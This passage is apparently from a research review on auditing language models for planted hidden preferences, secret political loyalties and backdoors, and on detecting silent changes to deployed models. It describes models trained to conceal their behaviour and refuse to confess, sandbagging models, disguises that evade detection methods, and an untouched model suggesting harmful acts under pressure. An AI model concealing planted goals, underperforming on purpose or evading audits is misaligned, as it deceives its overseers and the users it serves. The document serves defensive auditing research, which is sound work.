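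The agent questions a model and then submits ten guesses about the model's behaviour. It succeeds if any guess is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many openings, which the audited model continues as plain text | 58.0% |
| A helper model sets up conversations in which the audited model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
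| A helper model writes the first words of many answers, which the audited model must continue | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The techniques in the middle of the table were useful only when a helper model applied them many times. Without the helper, the agent never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools did harm by producing false leads. Models adjusted towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and agents that read Petri's transcripts spent much of their effort following leads from the transcripts instead of their own.

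Making a model write the user's side of a conversation can reveal what triggers a planted preference. When the model that favoured Anthropic researchers did this, the users it invented claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies, and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. It had rarely found it through chat alone.

The training method made as much difference as the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues taught some models their behaviour through documents describing it and others through example conversations. They also trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with the weaker method, and in 22.2% on models trained on conversations with the stronger one. On the harder group, no tool improved on ordinary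 chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, so testing a tool only on the easier group would have greatly overstated how well it works.

These success rates do not measure false positives. All 56 models have a planted preference, and an agent that makes nine wrong guesses and one right one gets full credit. In a real audit, somebody would have to investigate all ten guesses, and the model might have no planted preference.

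### Training a model to report on itself

Two other projects add a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe its own behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained such weights on hundreds of models with known behaviours, then attached them to models not used in training. An agent with this tool succeeded in 59% of runs on the AuditBench models, against 53% with the next-best tool in the same comparison.

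The self-reports are unreliable, however. With the adapter, two models that deliberately underperformed described some form of underperformance in 33.0% of answers, but models that did not underperform also did so in 15.8%, a likelihood ratio of only about 2. The adapter also reported two other behaviours less often when the original model already had them (8% and 10% of answers) than when they were added after the adapter was trained (22% and 26%). A preference planted before the auditor trains the adapter would therefore be harder to find.

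*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) tested an "honest persona" on a public copy of the Marks model. The persona reads each answer after the model has written it and judges whether the model misbehaved. It flagged 96.6% of the answers that exploited an invented flaw and wrongly flagged 4.7% of the clean ones, while the model without the persona admitted no misbehavior.

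An ordinary model reviewing the same answers flagged only 46.1% of the bad ones but just 1.7% of the good ones, so its likelihood ratio was higher than the persona's (27 compared with 21). If one answer in 1,000 were bad, about 2.6% of the answers the ordinary model flagged would be bad, compared with 2.0% for the persona. Half the answers in the test set were bad, so the persona's overall accuracy of 96% is a poor guide to its precision in ordinary use.

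### Detection by what the auditor knew

Lamerton and Roger varied the auditor's knowledge instead of the tools. Their models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, encouraged extreme acts that would help one politician when the user already leaned that way. A fourth model, also with 7 billion parameters, was trained without the examples that taught the others when not to encourage such acts.

Lamerton and Roger used five kinds of fixed prompt. Some contained a direct question about the loyalty, some gave the model the start of a confession to finish, and others had the model write the user's messages or continue plain text. Each kind produced 30 answers per model at each level of knowledge, for a total of 600 answers per level. They then checked by hand every answer a grading model had flagged.

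| What the auditor knew | Verified detections in 600 answers | Highest rate for one model and method |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0 | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0 | 0% |
| The activation condition | 0 | 0% |
| The beneficiary | 29 | 17% |
| Both | 62 | 33% |

Finding no detections in 30 answers is compatible with a true rate as high as 11%. Finding none in 1,800 answers is much stronger evidence of a low rate, although the prompts came from a small hand-written set and other wording might have worked. Untouched versions of the models produced no verified confessions when prompts named the politician, so the 29 detections reflect the training.

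A rate of 17% per answer would be high enough for a real audit, since 30 answers would almost certainly include at least one detection. But the auditor would also have to recognise it. Models under this kind of questioning often invent hidden objectives, and Lamerton and Roger report that only 67% of the flagged answers passed their check. To count, a confession had to name the right politician, condition and behaviour, which only someone who already knows them can check.

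The results depended on sample size. In an earlier version of the work, which used ten answers in each combination instead of 30, Lamerton and Roger found that direct questioning never exposed the loyalty, even when the auditor knew the beneficiary. If each answer has a 10% chance of exposing the loyalty, ten answers will all miss it about 35% of the time.

### What average behaviour hides

On ordinary chat, the loyal models were almost indistinguishable from the originals. Lamerton and Roger compared each loyal model's probabilities for the next word fragment with those of its original. The Kullback–Leibler divergence was below 0.006 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) for all four. That limit is about the divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads 55.5% of the time.

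Someone who had both models and could read their exact probabilities might still tell them apart fairly quickly. Each fragment provides at most 0.006 nats of evidence on average, and odds of 1,000 to 1 require 6.9 nats, so about 1,150 fragments, or two pages of text, might be enough. But this would only show that somebody had retrained the model, which is also true after any legitimate update.

Watching average tone, or how often a model praises each politician, gives much less evidence. The divergence figure also leaves out nearly all of the loyalty itself, because ordinary chat rarely meets the activation condition. If one conversation in 100,000 met it, and the two models differed by a full nat per fragment in those conversations, this would add only 0.00001 nats to the average, 600 times less than 0.006. The small difference on ordinary chat is a side effect of training, and its size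 is a poor guide to the danger. In three further models that learned the loyalty from diluted data, the divergence was about six times as large, yet fixed prompts that named the beneficiary exposed the loyalty in only two of 450 answers.

### Innocent models that looked loyal

Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, in which an AI agent plays the user in a long conversation. Unless the agent knew both the beneficiary and the condition, its scores did not reliably separate loyal models from untouched ones. When it knew both, human readers saw the loyal behaviour in 40% to 70% of conversations with the four trained models. However, they saw it more often with the untouched 1.5-billion-parameter model (70%) than with the trained model of that size (40%).

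The unmodified model had no loyalty, but it complied when pressed. In one conversation, it first advised against violence, then suggested harmful actions after the agent, playing an angry supporter, complained that the model's ideas were too slow and weak. A model this compliant would probably have done the same for a supporter of any politician.

The scores could even mislead an auditor about which model to suspect. In the earlier version, the untouched models looked at least as alarming as the trained ones when the agent searched for hidden objectives in general. Lamerton and Roger suggest that the trained models had become better behaved overall because their training included many examples of refusing harmful requests.

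### Reading the training data instead

A developer can also search the training data for the examples that taught the preference. Lamerton and Roger mixed poisoned conversations with ordinary ones in three proportions and gave a language model 100 random conversations from each mixture. They asked it only to rate how concerning each conversation was as training data, from 1 to 5, without mentioning loyalties or politicians.

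| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Poisoned among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% |

In each of the three samples, two ordinary conversations received the top rating. The reviewer's false-positive rate therefore stayed at about 2%, and precision fell because there were fewer poisoned conversations. Across the samples, the reviewer caught nine of roughly 22 poisoned conversations, or 41%. If those rates held with one poisoned conversation in 1,000, precision would be about 2%. The reviewer would have to rate about 2,400 conversations to catch one poisoned example, and a person would have to read about 50 flagged conversations, which is still manageable.

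For these three mixtures, reading the data worked far better than questioning the finished models. The reviewer found nine poisoned conversations in 300 without any hints, whereas the fixed prompts produced two loyal answers in 450 after the auditor had learned the beneficiary's name. Lamerton and Roger point out that one poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation, and a single example in their data could contain instructions for political violence.

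That is also why the result may not hold for other preferences. A conversation that recommends a particular carmaker looks innocent on its own, and the bias appears only when someone compares thousands of conversations. An attacker might also conceal a preference in data that looks harmless, and Lamerton and Roger cite research suggesting that this is possible. Planting their loyalty took about 60,000 training conversations, but a simple backdoor with a fixed phrase worked every time after fewer than 1,000 examples, so a reviewer would have much less to find. An outside auditor who downloads a model usually has no training data to read.

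### Swapping the suspected beneficiary

An auditor can use a matched test to tell whether a model is loyal to one politician or complies with extremists in general. The auditor repeats the same conversations, changing only the name of the person who would benefit. A model that gives in to any angry user should do so about equally often for every name, while a model loyal to one politician should do so more often when that politician would benefit. Statistical screens for financial manipulation are based on the same reasoning, since they compare people who could gain with similar people who could not.

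Lamerton and Roger tried this on the 7-billion model, swapping in four other politicians. With fixed prompts that also described the activation condition, they detected the loyal behaviour in nine of 50 answers (18%) for the real beneficiary and in two to four of 50 (4% to 8%) for each of the others. Nine is not clearly different from four, but the rate for the real beneficiary was roughly two and a half to three standard errors above the combined rate for the other four. Petri's conversations gave a similar result on three of its four scores. In the earlier version, which had ten answers for each politician, the fixed prompts had shown no meaningful difference.

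The test distinguishes the beneficiary from other politicians much better when the conversations closely match the activation condition. In conversations written to resemble the training data, this model showed the loyalty 69.5% of the time for its beneficiary and never in 100 conversations about other politicians. But when Petri was given only the beneficiary and had to guess the condition, the swap showed no meaningful difference. An auditor therefore needs a good guess about both the beneficiary and the condition.

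Auditors also need to choose the comparison names carefully. The model trained without counterexamples showed the behaviour for some other politicians, especially those politically similar to the beneficiary. It did so in nine of 17 conversations for one of them and in none of 11 for another. Comparing the beneficiary only with close allies could therefore hide a loyalty like this one. The model may have learned from the public web to treat very different politicians differently, so they are also poor comparisons unless the auditor can run the same swap on an earlier version of the model.

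Nobody can swap a suspect for someone else without first having a suspect. If the auditor has none, each candidate beneficiary has to be tried with each possible activation condition:

number of combinations = candidates × conditions

The table assumes 20 conversations per combination, the number Lamerton and Roger used with Petri. It also assumes a test that wrongly flags 1% of innocent combinations. Candidates can serve as comparisons for each other, so separate control conversations are unnecessary.

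| Candidates | Conditions | Combinations | Conversations | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 100 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 2,000 | 1 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 10 |
| 200 | 50 | 10,000 | 200,000 | 100 |

Doubling both lists quadruples the number of tests. For the longest list, the auditor also needs a stricter threshold to avoid the 100 false alarms. If the right combination produced loyal behaviour in half of the conversations and the wrong ones in 5%, the auditor could flag a combination only when at least eight of 20 answers were loyal. This would catch the loyalty 87% of the time, with about a 3% chance of any false alarm in all 10,000 tests. With rates of 18% and 6%, closer to those of the fixed prompts, the auditor would need about 180 conversations for each combination, or 1.8 million in total.

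Lamerton and Roger say a brute-force search is impractical even for a moderately broad list, and suggest starting with the most likely candidates and grouping similar conditions together. Most developers could test twenty candidates under five conditions, but the real beneficiary might not be one of the twenty.

### Looking inside the model

Later work in 2026 tried to avoid needing such a list by examining the model's weights or its activations (the numbers it computes while reading a text). Such methods are most needed for preferences with no trigger phrase. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 models with hidden behaviours, including some that responded negatively when Elon Musk came up. Across six model sizes, the best-trained versions were negative in 55% to 100% of their answers about him and in at most 3% of other answers. Hughes and colleagues consider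 this the stealthiest attack in their collection because a defender who does not already suspect that Musk is the target has no unusual word to search for.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, search for the activation condition without knowing the beneficiary. They train a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's activations on thousands of ordinary prompts. The clean model learns how the suspect handles normal requests but gets no examples of the hidden behaviour. They then give both models a wide range of prompts, in 518 groups of ten, and rank the groups by how much the two models' activations differ.

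One test model favoured redistribution of wealth, but only when users said they worked for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Prompts that met both conditions differed from ordinary ones by 7 standard deviations, and prompts that nearly met them differed by 3.7. The method therefore responds to prompts similar to a trigger as well as to the trigger itself. This helps an auditor who doesn't know what to look for, since a broad collection of prompts may include one close to the trigger.

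The results were weaker on two Chinese models suspected of political censorship. Politically sensitive prompts about China differed by 5 standard deviations for Qwen2.5 but by only 0.85 for DeepSeek, and no relevant group reached DeepSeek's top ten. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that even a strong result could not show that anyone had planted the behaviour. Their method also requires a trusted anchor model, and they tested it only on models with 7 to 9 billion weights. It cannot find a preference that affects ordinary answers all the time, because the imitation would learn that preference too.

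*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares a suspect model with the public model it was fine-tuned from. The best method in the paper translates the changes in the weights into a ranked list of words. In 11 of 12 settings, one of the first ten words named the hidden behaviour. One test model had a negative view of Musk, and its target words included "broken", "reckless" and "failures". A real auditor would not know in advance which words on the list mattered.

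They also trained control models on the same prompts with innocent answers, which showed that some apparent successes were false. A version of the method that searches for triggers often ranked the true trigger first or second, but it ranked the same word just as highly in the controls, so it was detecting the subject of the training data whether or not the model treated that subject unfairly. Attackers can also disguise the behaviour. Some disguises hid it from methods that compare activations or answers, and others hid it from methods that compare weights. Petrowitsch and colleagues found no single method that withstood both kinds of disguise.

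Another test measures how easily a model learns a suspected behaviour. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) briefly train the model on examples of the behaviour, changing only a small part of its weights. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden situation tends to learn to show it everywhere faster than a model that doesn't have it. The test distinguished seven AuditBench models from an untouched one, even though the examples were related but not identical to the hidden behaviours.

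The auditor doesn't need to know the activation condition for this test, so it could remove one of the two lists from the matched search. With 200 candidates and 50 conditions, the auditor would do 200 short training runs instead of testing 10,000 combinations. But the auditor still has to guess the behaviour. Kane and colleagues chose the seven models partly because their behaviour was clear, and they did not include the model with a secret loyalty to Russia.

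### Small models and artificial preferences

Lamerton and Roger trained all 32 billion weights of their largest model on artificial conversations. An auditor cannot detect a loyalty that fails to activate, and the loyalty they planted often failed to activate outside conversations like those in its training. The three models trained on diluted data showed it in 55.5% to 64.5% of conversations like those in their training. But when Petri was given both the beneficiary and the condition, it brought out the behaviour in only three of 60 conversations. Some audits may therefore have missed the loyalty because it worked poorly, and a loyalty that rarely activates does less harm.

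Lamerton and Roger reply that an attacker with more resources and better data could close this gap, which would make the real threat more serious than their results suggest. Closing the gap would not necessarily make the loyalty harder to find. In the earlier version, they noted that the 32-billion-parameter model served its beneficiary more precisely than the smaller models did, and that this might also make such loyalties easier to detect. They have not tested larger models, and they did not examine the model's internals, though they encourage others to do so.

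AuditBench has a different bias because researchers trained each of its behaviours separately into a finished model. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity. A preference acquired gradually during pre-training might leave no such trace, so tools that examine activations could do worse on it than they did on AuditBench's models.

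## Detecting that a deployed model has changed

The models in those experiments stayed the same during the audits, but a company may retrain, compress or replace a commercial model the day after an audit, often without telling anyone. Change detection tests whether the model still behaves as it did before. This can be easier than finding a planted preference, because some tests don't require the tester to guess whom the preference benefits or what activates it. The changes a test can detect depend on what the tester compares the model with.

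### Choosing a baseline

The obvious baseline is the model's own earlier version. Comparing this month's answers with last month's can expose a preference that someone planted in between, but not one that was there from the first day, because both versions have it.

Earlier versions also disappear. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) reports an attempt to repeat an audit of four models, three of which were no longer available under the same identifier or by the same route. A tester who stored the old answers can still use them, but only for the questions asked at the time.

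A regulator or customer might instead compare the deployed model with a certified copy that somebody has examined and approved. This would reveal any later substitution or retraining, but not a secret loyalty that the certifier missed. The copy must also be the right one. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that the model described in compliance documents may not be the one that customers get.

Of these baselines, only a comparison with similar models from other developers can expose a preference present from the first day. As with peer groups in markets, the comparison misses any slant that the whole group shares. It also produces many false leads, because models from different companies differ in harmless ways too.

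A tester can learn more by combining baselines. If a model praises one carmaker more than competing models do, but no more than its own earlier version did, the cause was probably already present in the earlier version.

### Log-probability tracking

Some services show customers the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives to the likeliest next word fragments. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a cheap test on these figures:

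1. Send the model a one-letter prompt, "x", and ask for a single fragment of output. The service returns between 5 and 20 of the likeliest fragments with their log-probabilities.
2. Repeat the request, for example ten times. The figures vary slightly because the service processes requests in changing batches and on different machines.
3. Do the same at a later date. If a response lacks a fragment that appears in others, fill the gap with the lowest log-probability in that response, since the true value cannot be higher.
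4. Average each fragment's log-probability over the earlier responses and over the later ones.
5. Calculate the test statistic S, which is the average absolute difference between the earlier and later averages.

Here is an invented example with three fragments:

| Fragment | Earlier average | Later average | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.50 | −0.53 | 0.03 |
| B | −1.20 | −1.10 | 0.10 |
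| C | −3.00 | −3.20 | 0.20 |

S is 0.33 divided by 3, or 0.11. To decide whether that is more than ordinary fluctuation, the tester uses a permutation test. The tester pools all 20 responses, splits them at random into two groups of ten, calculates S for those groups, and repeats this many times. If the model has not changed, the S from the real split into earlier and later responses should be typical of the values from random splits. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits give an S of at least 0.11, the p-value is 0.003, and the tester concludes that something has changed.

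The permutation test needs no formula for the fluctuations, but it assumes they are alike in both periods. If the servers were much busier in one period, the test might flag an unchanged model as changed.

One letter is enough because retraining usually alters all of a model's weights, which shifts its probabilities even on unrelated text. A tester could therefore detect that someone had retrained a model to plant a preference, even if no test met the condition that activates it. The models with a planted loyalty in Lamerton and Roger's experiment differed only slightly from the originals on ordinary chat, but this method is designed to detect slight differences.

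### How small a change the method detects

Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open models by fine-tuning them on between 1 and 512 examples, deleting some of the weights, or adding random noise to the weights. They then compared their method with two others by AUC (area under the curve), which here is the probability that the test statistic is higher when comparing an altered model with the original than when comparing the original with itself. A method no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

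| Method | What it compares | AUC | Yearly cost of hourly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Probabilities of one fragment | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra exam | Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | Text of answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs are for one endpoint (one model offered by one provider) at the price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The 95% confidence intervals of the top two methods overlap, so the difference in overall accuracy is uncertain, but the exam costs over 2,000 times as much as log-probability tracking. The exam was also worse at detecting the smallest changes. Log-probability tracking reached an AUC of 0.9 when about one weight in 1,000 was missing, while the exam reached it only when one in 16 was missing, and model equality testing only when one in two was.

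All three methods performed poorly on low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), a popular technique that saves compute by training a small set of added weights. In one model, LoRA changed the weights about 3,000 times less than ordinary fine-tuning did after one example, and 250 times less after 256 examples. An attacker might choose LoRA because such small changes are hard to detect.

The benchmark probably exaggerates this weakness, because it used the same very low learning rate (the size of each training step) for both kinds of fine-tuning. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) trained low-rank updates at a learning rate 100 times higher, with 2,000 examples each. Their medical and legal updates changed 8% to 16% of the models' answers on other subjects, which should be much easier to notice.

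### Hourly monitoring of 189 endpoints

A test with a high AUC can still produce too many false alarms. Testing an endpoint hourly means 8,760 tests a year, so a false-positive rate of 1% would produce about 88 false alarms per endpoint.

In their field study, Chauvin and colleagues therefore used a much stricter rule. They sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints from ten providers over more than four months, and compared each run of 24 responses with the next. They recorded a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means the probability of a typical fragment has risen or fallen by a factor of about 2.7. The rule prevented most false alarms, but it made the method much less sensitive than it had been in the benchmark.

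They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2 per endpoint per year, while OpenAI's 19 endpoints had no suspected changes. Of the 37, 34 were in open-weight models, which anyone can download. Customers might expect these models to stay the same because their published weights don't change.

When the researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, nobody can calculate the precision of these alerts. At least one change looks harmless, because the fragments at a Chutes endpoint changed but their probabilities did not, which suggests a superficial change in the software that converts the model's output into text.

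Comparing each day with the day before could also miss a large change that a provider makes in many small steps. Comparing each day with the first day would catch this, but harmless changes would accumulate too.

The method works only where providers return log-probabilities. Of 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, 23% did. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output per request to GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes each test more expensive. A dishonest provider could also recognise the one-letter requests and send them to the old model. Chauvin and colleagues argue that being caught would hurt a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

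### Tests that need only the model's text

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method for services that return only text. It uses prompts for which the model is almost equally likely to give either of two answers.

A model chooses between fragments according to their scores and a setting called the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. If only two fragments are in contention, and the first leads the second by a margin m, the model chooses the first with probability

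1 / (1 + e^(−m/T))

where T is the temperature. Suppose that retraining raises the first fragment's lead by just 0.01.

| Lead before and after | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 → 0.01 | 50.0% → 50.2% | 50% → 99.995% |
| 1 → 1.01 | 73.1% → 73.3% | 100% → 100% |

If a prompt has two equally likely answers, a tiny change to the model can make it give one of them almost every time when the temperature is near zero, so a few requests are enough to detect the change. A prompt with a clear favourite gets the same answer before and after. Chauvin and colleagues prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, tied prompts become ever more sensitive to almost any small change, while untied prompts become useless for detecting it.

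Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but rounding makes them more common, and small variations in processing can change which answer the model gives when scores are close. To find near-ties, B3IT sends very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It then records 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a reference, and later checks each prompt three times. One prompt would not be enough, because if two answers are equally likely, all three checks will give the same answer a quarter of the time even when the model has not changed.

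On an extended version of the benchmark, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The next-best text-only method reached 0.61 at a similar price and 0.88 for $67 a year.

In a field trial, the researchers checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. The trial counted only changes that lasted at least four days, so it would have missed the change to Grok's instructions in May 2025, which lasted several hours. B3IT might also miss a fault that affects only some requests. Chauvin and colleagues mention bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they degraded 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. At that rate, only two or three of B3IT's 15 daily requests would have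 been affected.

Resellers pose a related problem, since they may charge for an expensive model and supply a cheaper one. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, compare a reseller's answers with a reference set from the official service. They give the model five simple requests, such as picking a number or a colour, 50 times each. Models differ in how often they give each answer, so the frequencies help identify the model. For the four models they examined most closely, the method gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time and cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents per audit.

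Those tests swapped one complete model for another, a much larger change than a planted preference would be. The fingerprint also changed when the model had not. When Miao and colleagues gave the real DeepSeek model a harmless extra instruction, such as answering in lower case, it failed at least 99% of audits with each of the four instructions tested. A failed audit is therefore evidence that the service behaves differently, but not that the reseller has swapped the model. The audit also can't reveal a secret loyalty in the official model, because an honest reseller's copy will match it and pass.

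### Testing one behaviour at a time

Developers retrain models so often that merely detecting a change may be of little use. Richter and colleagues instead test whether a chosen behaviour has shifted by more than a tolerated amount.

The tester needs a scoring function, which gives each answer a number from 0 to 1, such as how toxic it is. The test sends the same prompts to the baseline model and the current one, and scores both sets of answers. A small neural network, trained on the scores so far, converts each score into a value φ that tends to be higher for the baseline than for the current model. The test then updates a running total W, which starts at 1:

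new W = old W × (1 + φ(baseline score) − φ(current score)) / e^ε

W is the wealth of a sceptic who starts with 1 and bets that the model has changed, at odds that are fair if it hasn't. The alarm goes off if W reaches 20. By Ville's inequality, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the test runs.

The number ε is the tolerance. If φ is higher for the baseline by 0.02 on average, an ε of 0.01 still allows W to grow, by at most about 1% per prompt, but an ε of 0.03 makes it shrink. To choose ε for toxicity, Richter and colleagues measured how far the scores of Meta's Llama 3 shifted when they changed only its sampling settings, such as the temperature. The shift was 0.0038, which is a reasonable minimum ε for a strict auditor. The distance between Llama 3 and a version trained to refuse fewer requests was 0.076.

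To test detection, they removed the safety training from three models in stages and set the tolerance to zero. Even the least altered versions of Llama 3 triggered the alarm in almost 80% of runs of up to 2,000 prompts. When they compared each model with itself, the false-positive rate stayed below 5%, which means at most one false alarm in 24 runs per model. With so few runs, the mathematical guarantee is a better reason to trust that the false-positive rate is low.

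They also fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks. With a low tolerance, the test flagged all five models in every run, because their toxicity had changed. The most toxic of the five, trained on tasks such as describing computer code and detecting stereotypes, was more toxic than the version trained to refuse less. Someone looking for a planted preference would have to investigate all five models and would find none.

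The tester must choose which behaviour to score before running the test, because the test uses only the scores. A toxicity score would not help detect a new preference for a carmaker. A tester could score how favourable each answer is to that carmaker, but only after thinking of it as a possible beneficiary. Some behaviours, such as deception, have no reliable score yet.

The choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of score. Richter and colleagues say their test is not designed to detect isolated changes such as backdoors. If one prompt in 10,000 activated a backdoor, a run of 4,000 prompts would have a 67% chance of including none that did.

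### Describing differences nobody named in advance

Model diffing means searching for differences between two models without deciding beforehand what they might be. The simplest approach is to give both models the same prompts and have a third model describe how the answers differ. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) do this with 1,000 real user prompts. They group similar differences, summarise each group as a claim, and check the claims on 500 new prompts.

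Researchers compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found undocumented changes in style. The newer version used tables in 13.9% of answers, up from 0.7%, and about twice as many of its answers contained equations. Their method also detected that a model other researchers had trained on risky financial advice tended to give harmful advice. The claim that it had this tendency applied to only 3.4% of the new prompts, but it always identified the right model when it applied.

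The method failed on a model trained to assume that its user was a woman, detecting only side effects of the training, such as shorter answers. Kempf and colleagues found that the model had never expressed the assumption in its answers to the test prompts, so comparing the answers could not have revealed it. A planted preference with a rare activation condition would be missed in the same way.

A tester who can see a model's scores for all possible fragments can also look at words the model almost produced. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs ordinary web text through a fine-tuned model and the model it came from. At each point in the text, it lists the roughly 100 fragments whose scores rose most after fine-tuning, then picks out the fragments that appear on the most lists.

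Kocher and colleagues tried this on a public copy of the model from Marks's auditing game, which had learned 52 invented flaws in reward models and how to hide them. The resulting list of words pointed to at least a third of the flaws. For example, it included "chocolate", and one flaw was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. But the researchers already knew the flaws, and an auditor who didn't might have ignored words such as "math" and "Tech". Because the baseline is the model before fine-tuning, a preference from pre-training would not appear.

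Goodfire's *model diff amplification* exaggerates the differences to bring out rare behaviour. It generates text from artificial scores:

amplified score = score after + α × (score after − score before)

If an update doubled the odds of a word, setting α to 3 would raise them to 16 times their original value, so a tester would need far fewer samples to see a rare response. Kocher and colleagues point out that the text becomes incoherent if α is too high.

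Other methods compare the models' internal activity. A crosscoder learns a common list of features, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept, that together describe the activity of two models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserved part of the list for features that only one of the models has. This allowed them to compare models from different developers:

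- **Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1:** Qwen had a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, and Llama had one for American exceptionalism.
- **OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model:** GPT-OSS had a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text, and the DeepSeek model had a Communist Party feature like Qwen's.

Turning the features up and down confirmed that they affect behaviour. When the researchers turned up the copyright feature, GPT-OSS refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Earlier research had led them to expect the political features, but the copyright feature surprised them, so it is the best evidence here that model diffing can find something unknown. The DeepSeek model was built on Qwen3-8B, so comparing those two would probably have hidden the Communist Party feature.

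Most of the features that the crosscoder assigned to a single model did not reflect a meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also varied between training runs. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared in only four. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about how any feature got into its model, so the method can't show that anyone planted one.

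Crosscoders have been less reliable for comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version, which is the comparison a developer would need when checking an update. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* describes fundamental problems with using them this way. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that a later variant recovered features related to the trained-in behaviour in all ten test models, while an earlier variant did so in six.

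### Legitimate updates and shifting markets

Legitimate updates cause many false alarms because they change behavior far beyond their purpose. When Usama and Qadir trained a Qwen model on medical questions, 22.1% of its medical answers and 9.9% of its other answers changed. Rerunning the old model with different batches changed only 0.7% of answers. Outside medicine, 7.7% of answers switched between right and wrong, but average accuracy rose by just 1.1 percentage points, so a developer watching average accuracy would have noticed very little.

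Another update was supposed to teach the model to classify science and technology news as business. In the training examples, business was always option C. The model partly learned to prefer the letter C, and when its answers to unrelated questions changed, over 80% changed to C. An auditor who didn't know about the training data might have mistaken this for deliberate tampering.

Shifting market conditions cause similar trouble for trading surveillance. In a crisis, most prices swing more widely, so alerts calibrated in a calm month go off across the market. A surveillance team can partly correct for this by comparing each share with the rest of the market. Developers have a better option because they can put identical questions to the old and new versions of a model, whereas nobody can rerun yesterday's trading under calmer conditions.

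A market crisis rarely has anything to do with the account under surveillance, but an update is one of the most likely ways for a planted preference to get into a model. If the developer resets the baseline after every update, the new baseline will include any preference that arrived with the update. A log of authorised changes helps identify unauthorised ones, but it doesn't help detect tampering inside an authorised update.

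Usama and Qadir suggest that developers declare before training which questions an update should affect. The developers would also publish a digital fingerprint of the declaration so that they can't alter it later. A tester then asks questions outside the declared area and counts the changed answers. If none of the first 172 answers has changed, the tester can certify, with at most a 5% chance of error, that the update changes no more than 2% of answers outside that area.

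Ordinary updates fail such tests badly. To make an update pass, developers can also train the new model to reproduce the old one's decisions on a sample of everyday prompts. With this training, several kinds of update met a 5% limit. A preference that affects one answer in 10,000 would still pass, though fewer harmless changes would obscure it.

The certificates apply only to answers that amount to a decision, such as a multiple-choice option. In open-ended chat, rerunning the same model with different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of responses, and no update could be certified.

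## Reviewing live conversations and escalating what is found

A test that compares two versions of a model uses questions the tester chose, so it can easily miss a preference that the model shows only in rare situations. Real users bring up far more situations than any tester does, so developers also review live conversations. An AI model usually reads these first, because people could read only a tiny fraction of them.

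### Starting from unhappy users

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI looked for failures in ChatGPT that its tests did not cover. An AI judge, a model that evaluates another model's work, searches past conversations for signs that the user's mood got worse. It then considers whether ChatGPT did anything wrong that might explain the change, quotes the evidence and rates the severity from 0 to 7. AI models then group similar cases so that researchers can see common themes. The judge reads only conversations from users whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

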